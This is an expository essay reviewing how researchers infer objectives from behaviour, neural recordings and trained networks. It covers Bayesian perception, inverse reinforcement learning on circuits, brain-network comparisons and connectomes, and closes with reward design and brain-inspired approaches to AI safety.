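Suppose four out of five peas land 1 centimeter to the left of where a person aims, and the fifth lands 4 centimeters to the right. To minimize the average squared error, she should aim straight at the target. To minimize the average size of the error, she should aim 1 centimeter to the right, so that four peas hit the target and one misses by 5 centimeters. Where she aims is therefore evidence of how much she minds large errors.

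Körding and Wolpert varied how lopsided the scatter was and found that the loss from an error grew roughly with its square when the error was small, but more slowly when it was large. A loss function with a single power of about 1.7 fitted reasonably well. In the example above, somebody with that loss function would aim about 0.4 centimeters to the right.

But this assumes that people had learned the scatter correctly. In the same example, a person with squared loss would also aim 0.4 centimeters to the right if she thought stray peas came 12 percent of the time instead of 20. Körding and Wolpert gave people a lot of practice, which makes a large mistake less likely, but their estimate still depends on what people believed.

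The loss function can also change with the feedback. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* describes a reaching experiment with a lopsided scatter of this kind. People who saw the size of their miss corrected for the average shift, while those who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, which produces the most hits. People seem to have adopted whichever standard the experiment let them apply, so these measurements probably do not reveal a fixed goal of the motor system.

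### When varying the noise is enough

Observers A and B suggest a general strategy of testing people at several levels of sensory noise. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when this succeeds. They consider loss functions of the form |error|ᵖ, where a larger p penalizes large errors more relative to small ones. Squared loss has p = 2, and p = 0 stands for a loss that rewards only exact answers.

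With one low level of noise, an experimenter can recover how precisely the brain registers each stimulus. If the loss function is known, the prior can be recovered too. But if both are unknown, they trade off according to an exact rule. Two models fit equally well when

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4),

where J, the Fisher information, measures how precisely the brain registers a stimulus. Suppose that J is four times as large for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. A person with squared loss who expects all orientations equally will then behave like a person with p = 4 who thinks vertical lines are twice as likely as diagonal ones. With p = 8, the second person would have to think them eight times as likely.

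Hahn and colleagues prove that two levels of noise usually remove this ambiguity, under these conditions:

- The stimulus varies along one dimension, such as orientation, either around a circle or within fixed limits.
- The brain registers it through a smooth, one-to-one transformation, which is the same at both noise levels, and adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.
- The prior is smooth and never zero.
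- The loss is |error|ᵖ, with p taken from a finite list: 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.
- The two noise levels are different and both small, and there are enough trials to establish how often the person gives each answer to each stimulus.
- The person is an ideal Bayesian observer.

The experimenter does not have to know either amount of noise. Symmetric noise in the person's movements and occasional random guesses do not spoil the result. The recovered prior and transformation are approximate, but they become more accurate as the noise shrinks.

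Some models are exceptions. Mathematically, they take up none of the space of possible models, just as a line takes up none of the area of a page. But scientists do not choose their models at random, and they often use one of the exceptions to model how people judge time. It combines Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus, with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Adding noise levels never separates this model's prior from its loss function. Hahn and colleagues suggest training people on an unusual set of time intervals to change their prior, and this works in simulations.

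They also reanalyzed an experiment by Vincent de Gardelle and his colleagues, in which people saw tilted patterns for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds and reproduced the tilt. Shorter viewing presumably meant more noise. Data from any one viewing time left the loss function uncertain, but all of the nearly 10,000 trials together favored a large exponent, such as 8, over the squared loss that researchers usually assume. The best-fitting prior was close to uniform. Girshick and her colleagues had found a preference for vertical and horizontal lines in people's expectations, but here it appeared in how precisely people registered each orientation.

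This is real progress on Bowers and Davis's complaint, because a modeler who meets the conditions can no longer freely trade changes in the prior against changes in the loss function. The conditions exclude some ordinary goals, such as the one behind Observer B's fear of tripping, because |error|ᵖ penalizes errors in both directions equally. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric losses to future research.

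### What the optimal observer takes for granted

All these methods assume that a person's answers are the best available by that person's own standard. An experiment where the standard was public helps show how much depends on this assumption. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed 24 people a line of 100 dots and told them that each dot was a child in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball, not very accurately, and people had to use where it landed to work out who had thrown it. They succeeded if their cursor covered the right child.

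The dots supplied the prior and the score supplied the loss function, so Acerbi and colleagues could calculate the best possible answer on every trial. People behaved roughly as a Bayesian observer would. They relied more on the ball when the children were more spread out and when the throw was short, and therefore more accurate. But they generally did worse than they could have. The best-fitting model added random variation to the inference or to the choice that followed it.

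Acerbi and colleagues could call this a shortfall because they had decided what counted as success. Without the score, a theorist might have looked for another loss function that made more of the same answers optimal. Theorists do something similar even when an experiment has an explicit goal. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, the stated goal was to finish as close as possible to a target, but other things also seemed to influence people. The model therefore includes a second penalty, for moving away from the endpoint they had originally planned.

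That penalty is plausible, since an unplanned movement takes effort. But suppose the experimenter shifts a participant's cursor by 1 centimeter and she corrects only 0.8 centimeters of it. She would do this if she minimized the squared error plus a quarter of the square of her correction, or if she cared only about accuracy but underestimated the shift by a fifth. She might also have estimated the shift correctly, tried to undo all of it, and failed. Assuming that she is optimal rules out this last possibility before anyone looks at the data.

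Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating answers from the fitted model and checking whether they show the same biases and variability as the real ones. A poor match is evidence against the ideal observer, but a good match is less informative, because a person could have learned the right answers by trial and error without anything in her head that corresponds to a prior or a loss function.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested this in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. Metamers are usually physically different lights that look the same. Here they are different combinations of prior and cost that call for the same behavior, like those of Observers A and B. Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one combination to another partway through an experiment.

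Suppose Observer A's steps suddenly become 1.41 centimeters lower on average, and underestimates are now penalized 5.3 times as heavily as overestimates. Halving the measurement is still best, so an observer who has simply learned to halve it has no reason to change. But an observer who keeps track of heights and penalties separately may notice one change before the other. If she notices the lower steps first, her answers will fall by about 0.71 centimeters and then recover as she learns the new penalties.

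Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that researchers had classically explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the view that people learn priors and loss functions in a task where they reproduced time intervals, but did not support it in a task where they aimed while the experimenters rotated the visual feedback about their movements. A loss function fitted to that kind of aiming may therefore summarize a habit accurately even if the brain never represents the loss.

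Even in the timing task, the experimenters set the costs. The experiment is evidence that people can learn what a task rewards and use that knowledge, but it doesn't show what their sense of time is for. Similarly, if the assumptions hold, the large exponent in the orientation experiment describes only how people weighed errors when asked to reproduce a tilt. The visual system may need orientation mainly to find the edges of objects or keep the body upright, and a different loss function might suit each job.

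## Objectives inferred from neural recordings and trained networks

Researchers can't instruct a patch of cortex the way psychologists can ask people to reproduce a tilt and pay them for accuracy, so they have to infer what its neurons are optimizing from their activity. Some use inverse inference to calculate which objective function would make the recorded activity optimal. Others train artificial neural networks on known objectives and check which network's activity best matches the brain's. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists both approaches among the ways to learn the brain's loss functions, a project it places at Marr's computational level.

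### Neurons as agents in a maze

Theorists usually guess what a circuit does, work out how an ideal circuit would do it, and compare the result with recordings. This doesn't help when nobody has a good guess. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) proposed inferring the function from the circuit's activity instead. They borrowed a method from machine learning called inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an agent's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. For example, if an agent in a maze keeps heading for the lower right corner, we can infer that there is a reward there, and then predict its route if the walls move.

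In their model, each neuron is an agent that can either fire or stay silent. Its surroundings are the other neurons and any input from outside, and the reward r depends on the state of the whole network and its input. The neurons' responses are optimal when they maximize

average reward − λ × coding cost.

The coding cost is the information that each neuron's responses carry about the rest of the network and the input, summed over all neurons. A neuron whose responses were unrelated to both would add nothing to the cost. The number λ sets the weight given to this cost. Chalk and colleagues use the reward function only to describe which states are useful, and do not assume that the neurons receive any reward signal.

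Chalk and colleagues tested their method on a simulated network of 8 neurons with an input that could take two values. The reward was 1 when exactly 2 neurons fired under one input, or exactly 6 under the other, and 0 otherwise. Eight neurons have 256 possible activity patterns, so there are 512 combinations of pattern and input, of which only 56 are rewarded. After optimizing the network, they tried to recover the reward from its activity alone. The rule was hard to guess from the activity or from the response curves of individual neurons. Although the method allowed a different reward for each of the 512 combinations, the estimates fell into two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the 56 rewarded combinations.

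In another simulation, seven neurons encoded whether most of seven pixels were on. Their responses changed smoothly with the number of active pixels, but the inferred reward changed abruptly between three and four, which revealed the rule. Applying this method to real recordings could narrow down what a sensory circuit encodes. But it could not show whether the frog's circuit encodes food or moving specks if the two always appeared together during the recordings.

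The method worked in these simulations, but the researchers had optimized both networks for a reward, so the method's main assumption was true. We also need to know what result it would give for a system that had not been optimized for anything.

### A reward function for two magnets

For a network with no outside input, Chalk and colleagues derive a formula for the reward:

r(σ) = nλ Σᵢ ln [ p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ) ] + constant.

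Here σ is a pattern of activity and n is the number of neurons. For each neuron i, the formula compares the probability of its current state, given the states of the others, with the overall probability of that state. A pattern gets a high reward if each neuron's state is more likely given the others' states than it is overall.

Suppose that two neurons are each active half the time and are in the same state 80 percent of the time. When they agree, each neuron's state has a probability of 0.8 given the other's, compared with 0.5 overall. When they disagree, the first number is 0.2. With λ set to 1 and the constant left out, the rewards are

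agreement: 2 × 2 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 1.88

disagreement: 2 × 2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −3.67.

(Maximizing the stated objective directly for two neurons gives rewards half this size, so the factor n in the published formula appears to be a slip. It makes no difference to which patterns get the higher reward.)

These rewards don't show that the pair's purpose is to agree. Some atoms behave like tiny magnets that point either up or down. Neighboring ones tend to line up because that takes less energy, while heat keeps knocking them out of line. At the right temperature, two such magnets each point up half the time and point the same way 80 percent of the time. The formula uses only these probabilities, so it gives the magnets the same rewards as the pair, 1.88 and −3.67. Yet hardly anyone would say that the magnets are trying to agree, or that they fail when they point in opposite directions.

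The resemblance is not a coincidence, because one version of the framework leads to the Ising model, as Chalk and colleagues point out. Physicists developed this model to describe magnets, and neuroscientists already use it to describe recordings. The formula gives every pattern the same reward only when the units are independent. It therefore detects statistical dependence, which it expresses as a reward because the derivation assumes that the system is optimal. Since the formula presupposes that the system has a goal, its output cannot be evidence that the system has one.

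The same premise makes it impossible to find a malfunction. If an injury lowers the two neurons' agreement from 80 to 60 percent, the formula gives agreement a reward of 0.73 instead of 1.88. The damaged pair therefore counts as optimal for a weaker preference rather than impaired. Penalties that the model leaves out also end up in the reward. Chalk and colleagues note that if firing uses energy, states with many active neurons may get lower rewards, and somebody could mistake this for part of the circuit's function.

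### Predicting how a network will adapt

Chalk and colleagues suggest that a circuit's objective stays the same under different conditions, even though its activity and the properties of its cells change. If so, a reward inferred under one set of conditions should predict how the network will adapt to another, for example after some of its cells die. In their simulations, such predictions became more accurate as they used more data to infer the reward.

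Comparing the neurons with the magnets helps to show which changes would make a good test. If λ doubled, the ratio of agreement to disagreement in a pair of optimal neurons would fall from four to one to two to one, so they would agree 67 percent of the time instead of 80. Doubling the magnets' absolute temperature has exactly the same effect. The prediction would therefore succeed for both, and could not show whether a system had a goal.

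Suppose instead that an experimenter halves the strength of the connection. Agreement falls to 67 percent in both the magnets and the neurons. The magnets stay at that level, but if the neurons can adapt and are still optimizing the same reward at the same cost, their connection will grow stronger until they again agree 80 percent of the time. This recovery would be good evidence that something in the network maintains the agreement, just as a room's return to 20 degrees is evidence of a thermostat, but it would not show what the agreement is for.

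Predictions of this kind can also eliminate mistaken objectives. In another simulation, 12 neurons formed a ring, and the reward was 1 when exactly four neighboring neurons were active together. Chalk and colleagues used a simplified model of this network, which did not determine a unique reward, so they had to assume something about the reward's form. They tried three assumptions:

- Only a few patterns earn a reward.
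- The reward depends on which pairs of neurons are active together.
- The reward depends only on how many neurons are active.

All three assumptions led to a reasonable fit to the true reward, but only the first two predicted how the network would respond to a higher coding cost. The third failed this test because it was wrong about four scattered neurons, which receive no reward. Such an assumption is unavoidable for large networks, because a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ patterns of activity, too many to estimate a separate reward for each. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what a plausible objective looks like, which is a normative assumption.

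Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be misleading if a network is only approximately optimal. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, allow for one source of imperfection in animals' behavior, a mistaken model of the world. They assume that the animal still chooses the best actions according to its model, and they call such behavior "rational but not optimal."

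Their method, inverse rational control, infers the reward and the mistaken model together. It first trains an artificial agent on a family of tasks with different rewards, laws of motion and amounts of sensory noise. It then searches for the settings that make the agent's actions most like the animal's. The researchers tested it on simulated agents doing a task called "catching fireflies," and it recovered the settings they had given the agents.

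Suppose a real animal keeps stopping short of the firefly. It may believe it has traveled farther than it has, or it may not think the last stretch is worth the effort. This is the same trade-off between prior and loss as before. If the animal just steers badly, the method will still fit some combination of beliefs and rewards to its behavior.

### Comparing brains with trained networks

Researchers who use trained networks do not have to calculate an objective, because they know what they trained each network to do. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues compared many networks with neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral visual pathway. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also better predicted how the neurons responded to pictures. This suggested that the need to recognize objects had shaped both the networks and the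 cortex.

In a typical comparison, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person. They find the weighted sum of the network units' activity that best predicts each neuron's response, then test the prediction on new pictures. In human brain scans, they predict the activity of voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, instead of single neurons. As with the rods, a good match is evidence for an objective only if networks with other objectives match less well.

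In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues launched Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict neural responses and behavior. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, generally scored higher on Brain-Score, but the relationship weakened among networks that labeled at least 70 percent of the photographs correctly. In 2023 Drew Linsley and his colleagues reported that as networks became still more accurate, they became worse at predicting responses in the inferior temporal cortex.

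This shows that researchers cannot expect a network to match the brain more closely just because it is better at the task. The area may still be for recognizing objects. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network may learn to tell them apart in ways that no monkey needs.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of different objectives, used more than 1.8 billion regressions to compare 224 networks with human brain activity. When other factors were kept the same, networks with quite different training objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well. For example, it made little difference whether a network had learned from images alone or by matching images with text. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many networks with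 clearly different internal representations got similarly high scores, so Conwell and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of comparison may be too flexible.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of variation, in the activity of networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that best matched human brain activity were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If the match comes mostly from what the networks share, we can learn little from it about the objective of any one network.

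Even a network that has never processed an image can predict visual brain activity well. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that activity in the later stages of human vision matches the way language models represent written descriptions of the same scenes. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, found that language models also accurately predict visual activity in macaques, which do not describe anything in words. The match in humans is therefore more likely to arise because descriptions mention the animals, people and places in a scene, which both species' brains distinguish, than because human vision has the objective of preparing scenes to be put into words.

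### Next-word prediction and German translation

Some researchers have made a similar argument about language, proposing that the brain's language system has the objective of predicting the next word. Language models learn mainly by making this prediction, and their internal activity is very good at predicting the brain activity of people who hear or read the same text. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the strongest models account for close to 100 percent of the variation that any model could explain in the brain's responses to sentences. Models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

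Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested this reasoning with brain scans of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 representations of the stories' words from language programs and scored how well each one predicted the brain activity. They then measured three other properties of each representation and calculated how closely each property correlated with the brain score.

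| What they measured about each representation | Correlation with its brain score |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.85 |
| How well it predicts the other representations | 0.86 |
| How well it predicts a representation from an English-to-German translation program | 0.78 |

The difference between the first two correlations was not statistically significant. The third was somewhat lower, but by the reasoning that supports next-word prediction, it would be strong evidence that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, even though none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth suggest that some representations contain more useful information of many kinds about language, which helps with predicting words, translating them and matching brain activity.

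They also compared the 12 layers, or processing stages, of the language model GPT-2 Small. The last layer predicts the next word best, so if the brain were predicting words in the same way, that layer should explain some brain activity that the others do not. But it explained essentially nothing beyond what the ninth layer did, and the ninth layer explained more overall.

Antonello and Huth do not take this as evidence against the theory that the brain predicts words. Brain scans may be too slow or too coarse to detect the predictions, or the brain may predict ideas rather than particular words. They say that people who favor the idea-prediction explanation need to specify what result would count against it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also distinguishes matching brain activity from computing what the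 brain computes. In that study, a measure of how unpredictable the words were did not track the changes from layer to layer in how well the model matched the brain.

In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and his colleagues reported that brain activity recorded before a word begins contains information about that word. This seemed to be more direct evidence of prediction. But "butter" often follows "peanut," so activity caused by hearing "peanut" will carry some information about "butter" even in a brain that predicts nothing. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues which found that such dependencies between words can explain the effect.

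### Tests that separate the networks better

Some newer methods make it harder for very different networks to get the same score. One is to restrict the weighted sums, because a sum over thousands of units can often predict a neuron's response even if no unit in the network behaves like that neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that networks with the same design and training images tend to predict the cortex about equally well. When the predictions could use only a few units, differences between networks became clearer, especially in V2, an early visual area. These results suggest that restricting the sums can help separate the effects of training from those of a network's design.

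*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on how brain areas relate to one another. The study compared 47 networks with the brain activity of 10 people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. On the standard measures, several networks with different designs, objectives and training data were practically tied for first in most brain areas. With weighted sums, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so there was almost no room for improvement.

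In their new test, Höfling and colleagues compare a network layer's pattern of matches across several brain areas with that of a real brain area. Suppose activity in area V4 of one person's brain matches V1, V4 and MT in another person's brain with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A network layer that resembles V4 should have a similar pattern. If one layer scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, they are tied on V4, but the second layer's pattern has a correlation of only 0.5 with the brain's. The researchers found that these patterns are very stable from person to person, that even top-ranked networks often fail to reproduce them, and that networks tied on the standard measure can differ sharply on this one.

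This is a much better way to reject a network as a model of the brain. But a network that fails may have the right objective but the wrong design or training images. To learn about objectives, researchers need to compare networks that differ only in what they were trained to do. The collection includes 26 networks that come close, since they share a basic design and were trained on different tasks with the same 4 million indoor scenes.

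What a network is trained to do sometimes clearly affects how well it matches brain activity. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examines responses to objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug. A late part of the human ventral visual pathway responds to them much as it does to animals, while networks with standard training do not. The researchers trained one network to group these objects with animals and another to group them with ordinary objects. The first had a correlation of 0.18 with activity in that area, compared with 0.11 for the second and 0.08 for a network with only standard training.

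That is good evidence that this brain area groups things by whether they look like animals, although all three correlations are small. The researchers chose the training because they already knew about the grouping, so the experiment tested one hypothesis about what the area represents rather than searching for its objective. The experiment also leaves open why the brain groups things this way. The grouping could help people notice animals quickly, or it could be a by-product of learning to recognize faces and bodies.

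### A fly's wiring and an assumed task

Some researchers have combined training with a connectome, a complete map of a circuit's connections. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated part of the fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome specified which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, but not how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips.

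Lappalainen and colleagues used no recordings from flies to build the model, but its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons, for example, respond more strongly when a light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the trained networks' typical prediction was right for all 32. Lappalainen and colleagues also tested versions of the model with less information.

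| Wiring | Trained to detect motion? | Preference for brighter or dimmer light | Whether a cell prefers a direction of motion | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Complete | No, unknown values chosen at random | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Individual connections and whether they excite or inhibit, but not the number of synapses | Yes | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
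| Only which types of cell connect | Yes | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The second row is the most informative about the task. Assuming that the circuit detects motion made the predictions much better, which is evidence that it does. But the comparison was with untrained networks, not with networks trained on another task, such as finding the outlines of objects or spotting an approaching predator. Lappalainen and colleagues say that they considered only one of the fly visual system's many computations. Training networks with the same wiring on different tasks, and checking which task leads to the best predictions of the recordings, would test more directly what the circuit computes.

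Such a test would still not establish what the circuit is for. A fly can use information about motion to keep its flight straight, judge when to land, or escape a swatter. A network trained only to detect motion does none of these things, so we cannot infer from its match with the recordings which use explains why flies have the circuit.

Networks with the full wiring and the right task did not always reach the same solution. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with identical wiring, starting from different values of the unknown parameters. A type of neuron called T4c, which prefers upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in some networks, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. The gap between the best and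 worst groups was only about 1 percent, but the ordering suggests that the assumed task is close to something the real circuit does. In the networks where T4c had the correct preference, the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the types of neuron that send signals to it, were also correct.

### What the wiring leaves open

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, is more optimistic about starting from connections. He used the fly's connectome to predict that six little-studied cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, because their connections suggest that they respond to lines and edges at particular orientations. Recordings can test this specific prediction, but it relies on knowing that the signals come from the fly's eye, and cells that respond to oriented edges may help do something else, as in Lehky and Sejnowski's network.

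A wiring diagram may not determine how a circuit behaves. The network that keeps track of eye position must hold a signal after its input stops. In a one-cell model of this, the cell excites itself through a connection of strength w, so its activity at each moment is w times what it was a moment earlier. If a brief input raises the activity to 1 and w is 1, the activity stays at 1, preserving the signal. If w is 0.5, the activity falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the signal soon fades. A diagram that recorded the connection but not its strength would be the same in both cases.

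Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem. They train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stands for the real circuit. The two networks have the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. As Beiran explained to the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), networks with the same connections can often do the same task with different internal activity. Recording from a few of the teacher's neurons can be enough to remove this ambiguity, and the theory helps identify which ones to record.

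In the example of the self-exciting cell, one recording would show whether w is 1 or 0.5. Some people with brain damage have an eye-position network that leaks in this way, so their eyes drift back toward the center when they look to one side. Doctors treat the leak as a defect because people need to hold their gaze steady. In a circuit for detecting sudden changes, the same fading signal could be what the animal needs.

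## What brain models can say about human objectives

A neuroscientist with a perfect model of somebody's brain would have to decide what "objective" means before looking for that person's objective in it. It could mean what evolution favored in the person's ancestors, what the brain's reward circuits signal, what the person pursues, or what the person endorses after thinking it over. All four often coincide, as when a hungry person eats lunch.

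### Contraception and diet soda

People find sex rewarding because ancestors who found it rewarding left more descendants. A couple who use contraception still get the reward but prevent the reproduction that explains why it exists. If their objective were whatever evolution favored, they would be making a mistake every time. Most such couples would say that they are doing what they want and that they approve of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dismiss as certainly false the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. On the selected-effect account, the function of a reward circuit may well be to produce descendants, but that need not be the person's objective.

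Artificial sweeteners separate the meanings in another way. Sweetness was a good sign of sugar, and so of energy, until chemists found substances that taste sweet but supply almost no energy. The reward system does not rely on taste alone, though. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water, because sensors in the gut also send the brain a signal when they detect sugar. Even with a full account of both signals, we would not know whether a particular person drinks diet soda for the taste or to lose weight, or whether she wishes she craved sweet things less.

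| Meaning of "objective" | Contraception | Diet soda |
|---|---|---|
| What evolution favored | Having descendants | Getting energy |
| What reward circuits signal | Sex is good | Sweetness is good, and so is sugar in the gut |
| What the person pursues | Sex without pregnancy | A sweet drink without the calories |
| What the person endorses on reflection | Usually the same | Perhaps the same, perhaps drinking water |

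Writers on this subject sometimes switch from one row to another. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes people who eat refined sugar as short-circuiting their drive for nutrition, and warns that when surroundings change faster than drives do, a brain will learn to pursue "the wrong goals." Its examples include addiction, which many addicts also regret. But if "wrong" means wrong by evolution's standard, contraception is an example too, though few people would count it as one.

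### When the best reward is not the designer's goal

The gap between the first two rows can arise even when a designer chooses the reward as well as possible, so modern life is not its only cause. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers usually reward the thing they want. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward would work best if the designer judged the agent by a separate measure, which they called fitness. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness, over the environments the agent might face, when that particular agent learns from it.

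In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for a single step. Drinking stopped its thirst for about ten steps on average, and it could not eat while thirsty. Its fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry, so water counted for nothing in itself. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. This one did best:

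| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal therefore lost an extra 0.04 if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst, though the size of the penalty mattered. Under some reward functions, the animal was thirsty much less often but ate less.

This animal had to learn where things were, and the penalty let it learn right away that drinking had helped. An animal that already knew the grid would not need the penalty, since it would know that drinking makes eating possible.

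Suppose a scientist recovered this reward function perfectly from the animal's brain. She could correctly conclude that the animal's reward system treats thirst as bad, but not that the designer cared about water. The bottom row is even more misleading, because it gives a fed animal twice as much reward for being thirsty, although nothing in the fitness measure favors thirst. The animal was so rarely in either of those states that the numbers hardly mattered. To infer the fitness measure from the reward function, the scientist would also need to know how the animal learns and what environments the designer had in mind.

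Real animals also have rewards that are only indirectly connected with survival. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. If exploring were rewarding only because it had led to food, the effect should fade once the food stops, but it doesn't. Curiosity is therefore probably built in, because exploring helped ancestors survive, even though a child exploring a cupboard isn't trying to survive or reproduce.

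### Three routes to the brain's loss functions

Mineault and colleagues are interested in such built-in rewards because they hope some could make AI systems safer. Their 2024 roadmap proposes three ways to find the brain's loss functions. Researchers could train networks on different objectives and see which networks resemble the brain. They could work out the reward function from the brain's reward circuits. Or they could catalog drives that many species share, such as hunger and parental care, and build them into artificial agents.

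The second route has the clearest mathematics. In the standard theory, many dopamine neurons signal a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward, V is the reward the animal expects from each situation onward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The roadmap suggests working backward from recordings of δ to r. Rearranging the equation gives

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next).

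If a monkey gets a drop of juice it did not expect, and expects nothing more, both values of V are 0, so a signal of 1 means a reward of 1. Once the monkey has learned to expect the juice after a light, V(now) is 1 and the same juice produces a signal of 0. But we would also record a signal of 0 from a monkey that expected nothing and got nothing. To infer the reward from the signal, researchers therefore need to know what the animal expects. In a laboratory they can often know this because they trained the animal, but it would be much harder with a person deciding whether to change careers.

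Mineault and colleagues point out that the reward function also has many components and changes over a lifetime. Water stops being rewarding once a thirsty person has had enough, but food never becomes completely unrewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat.

Networks' Brain-Score results for vision had hardly changed in six years, and Mineault and colleagues conclude that "a lack of identifiability" prevents researchers from reverse engineering the brain's objectives by the first route. They still call the larger project promising and ask for more discriminating tests. Höfling and colleagues published one such test in 2026.

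The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues proposes screening the human rewards that researchers find and leaving out the ones behind aggression and power-seeking. That is sensible, but the standard for screening has to come from what people endorse, because the brain's reward function may itself reward aggression.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks researchers should look for human drives in a small part of the brain. *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It starts life producing useless output and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.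 Genes specify its circuits in detail, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. As a deliberate oversimplification, Byrnes suggests that people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a person's brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how, on Byrnes's account, a fixed circuit could reward something as abstract as a colleague's respect. Parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when somebody tickles it. A Thought Assessor learns which situations come before laughter, and as the child's understanding grows, these come to include jokes. In this way, an innate reaction becomes attached to ideas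 that no gene could have specified. The essay supports this account but describes it as "far from validated in its details."

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing even the desire for justice to the steering subsystem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do everything human minds can.) He argues that if the game-playing program MuZero always received zero reward, it would act randomly forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organize parenting and sociability, and others that organize aggression. The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs a reward from somewhere, but not that the reward comes from the hypothalamus. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists would reject his view that the cortex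 learns from scratch. The rodent evidence is more direct, but extending it from parenting in mice to justice in people is a prediction.

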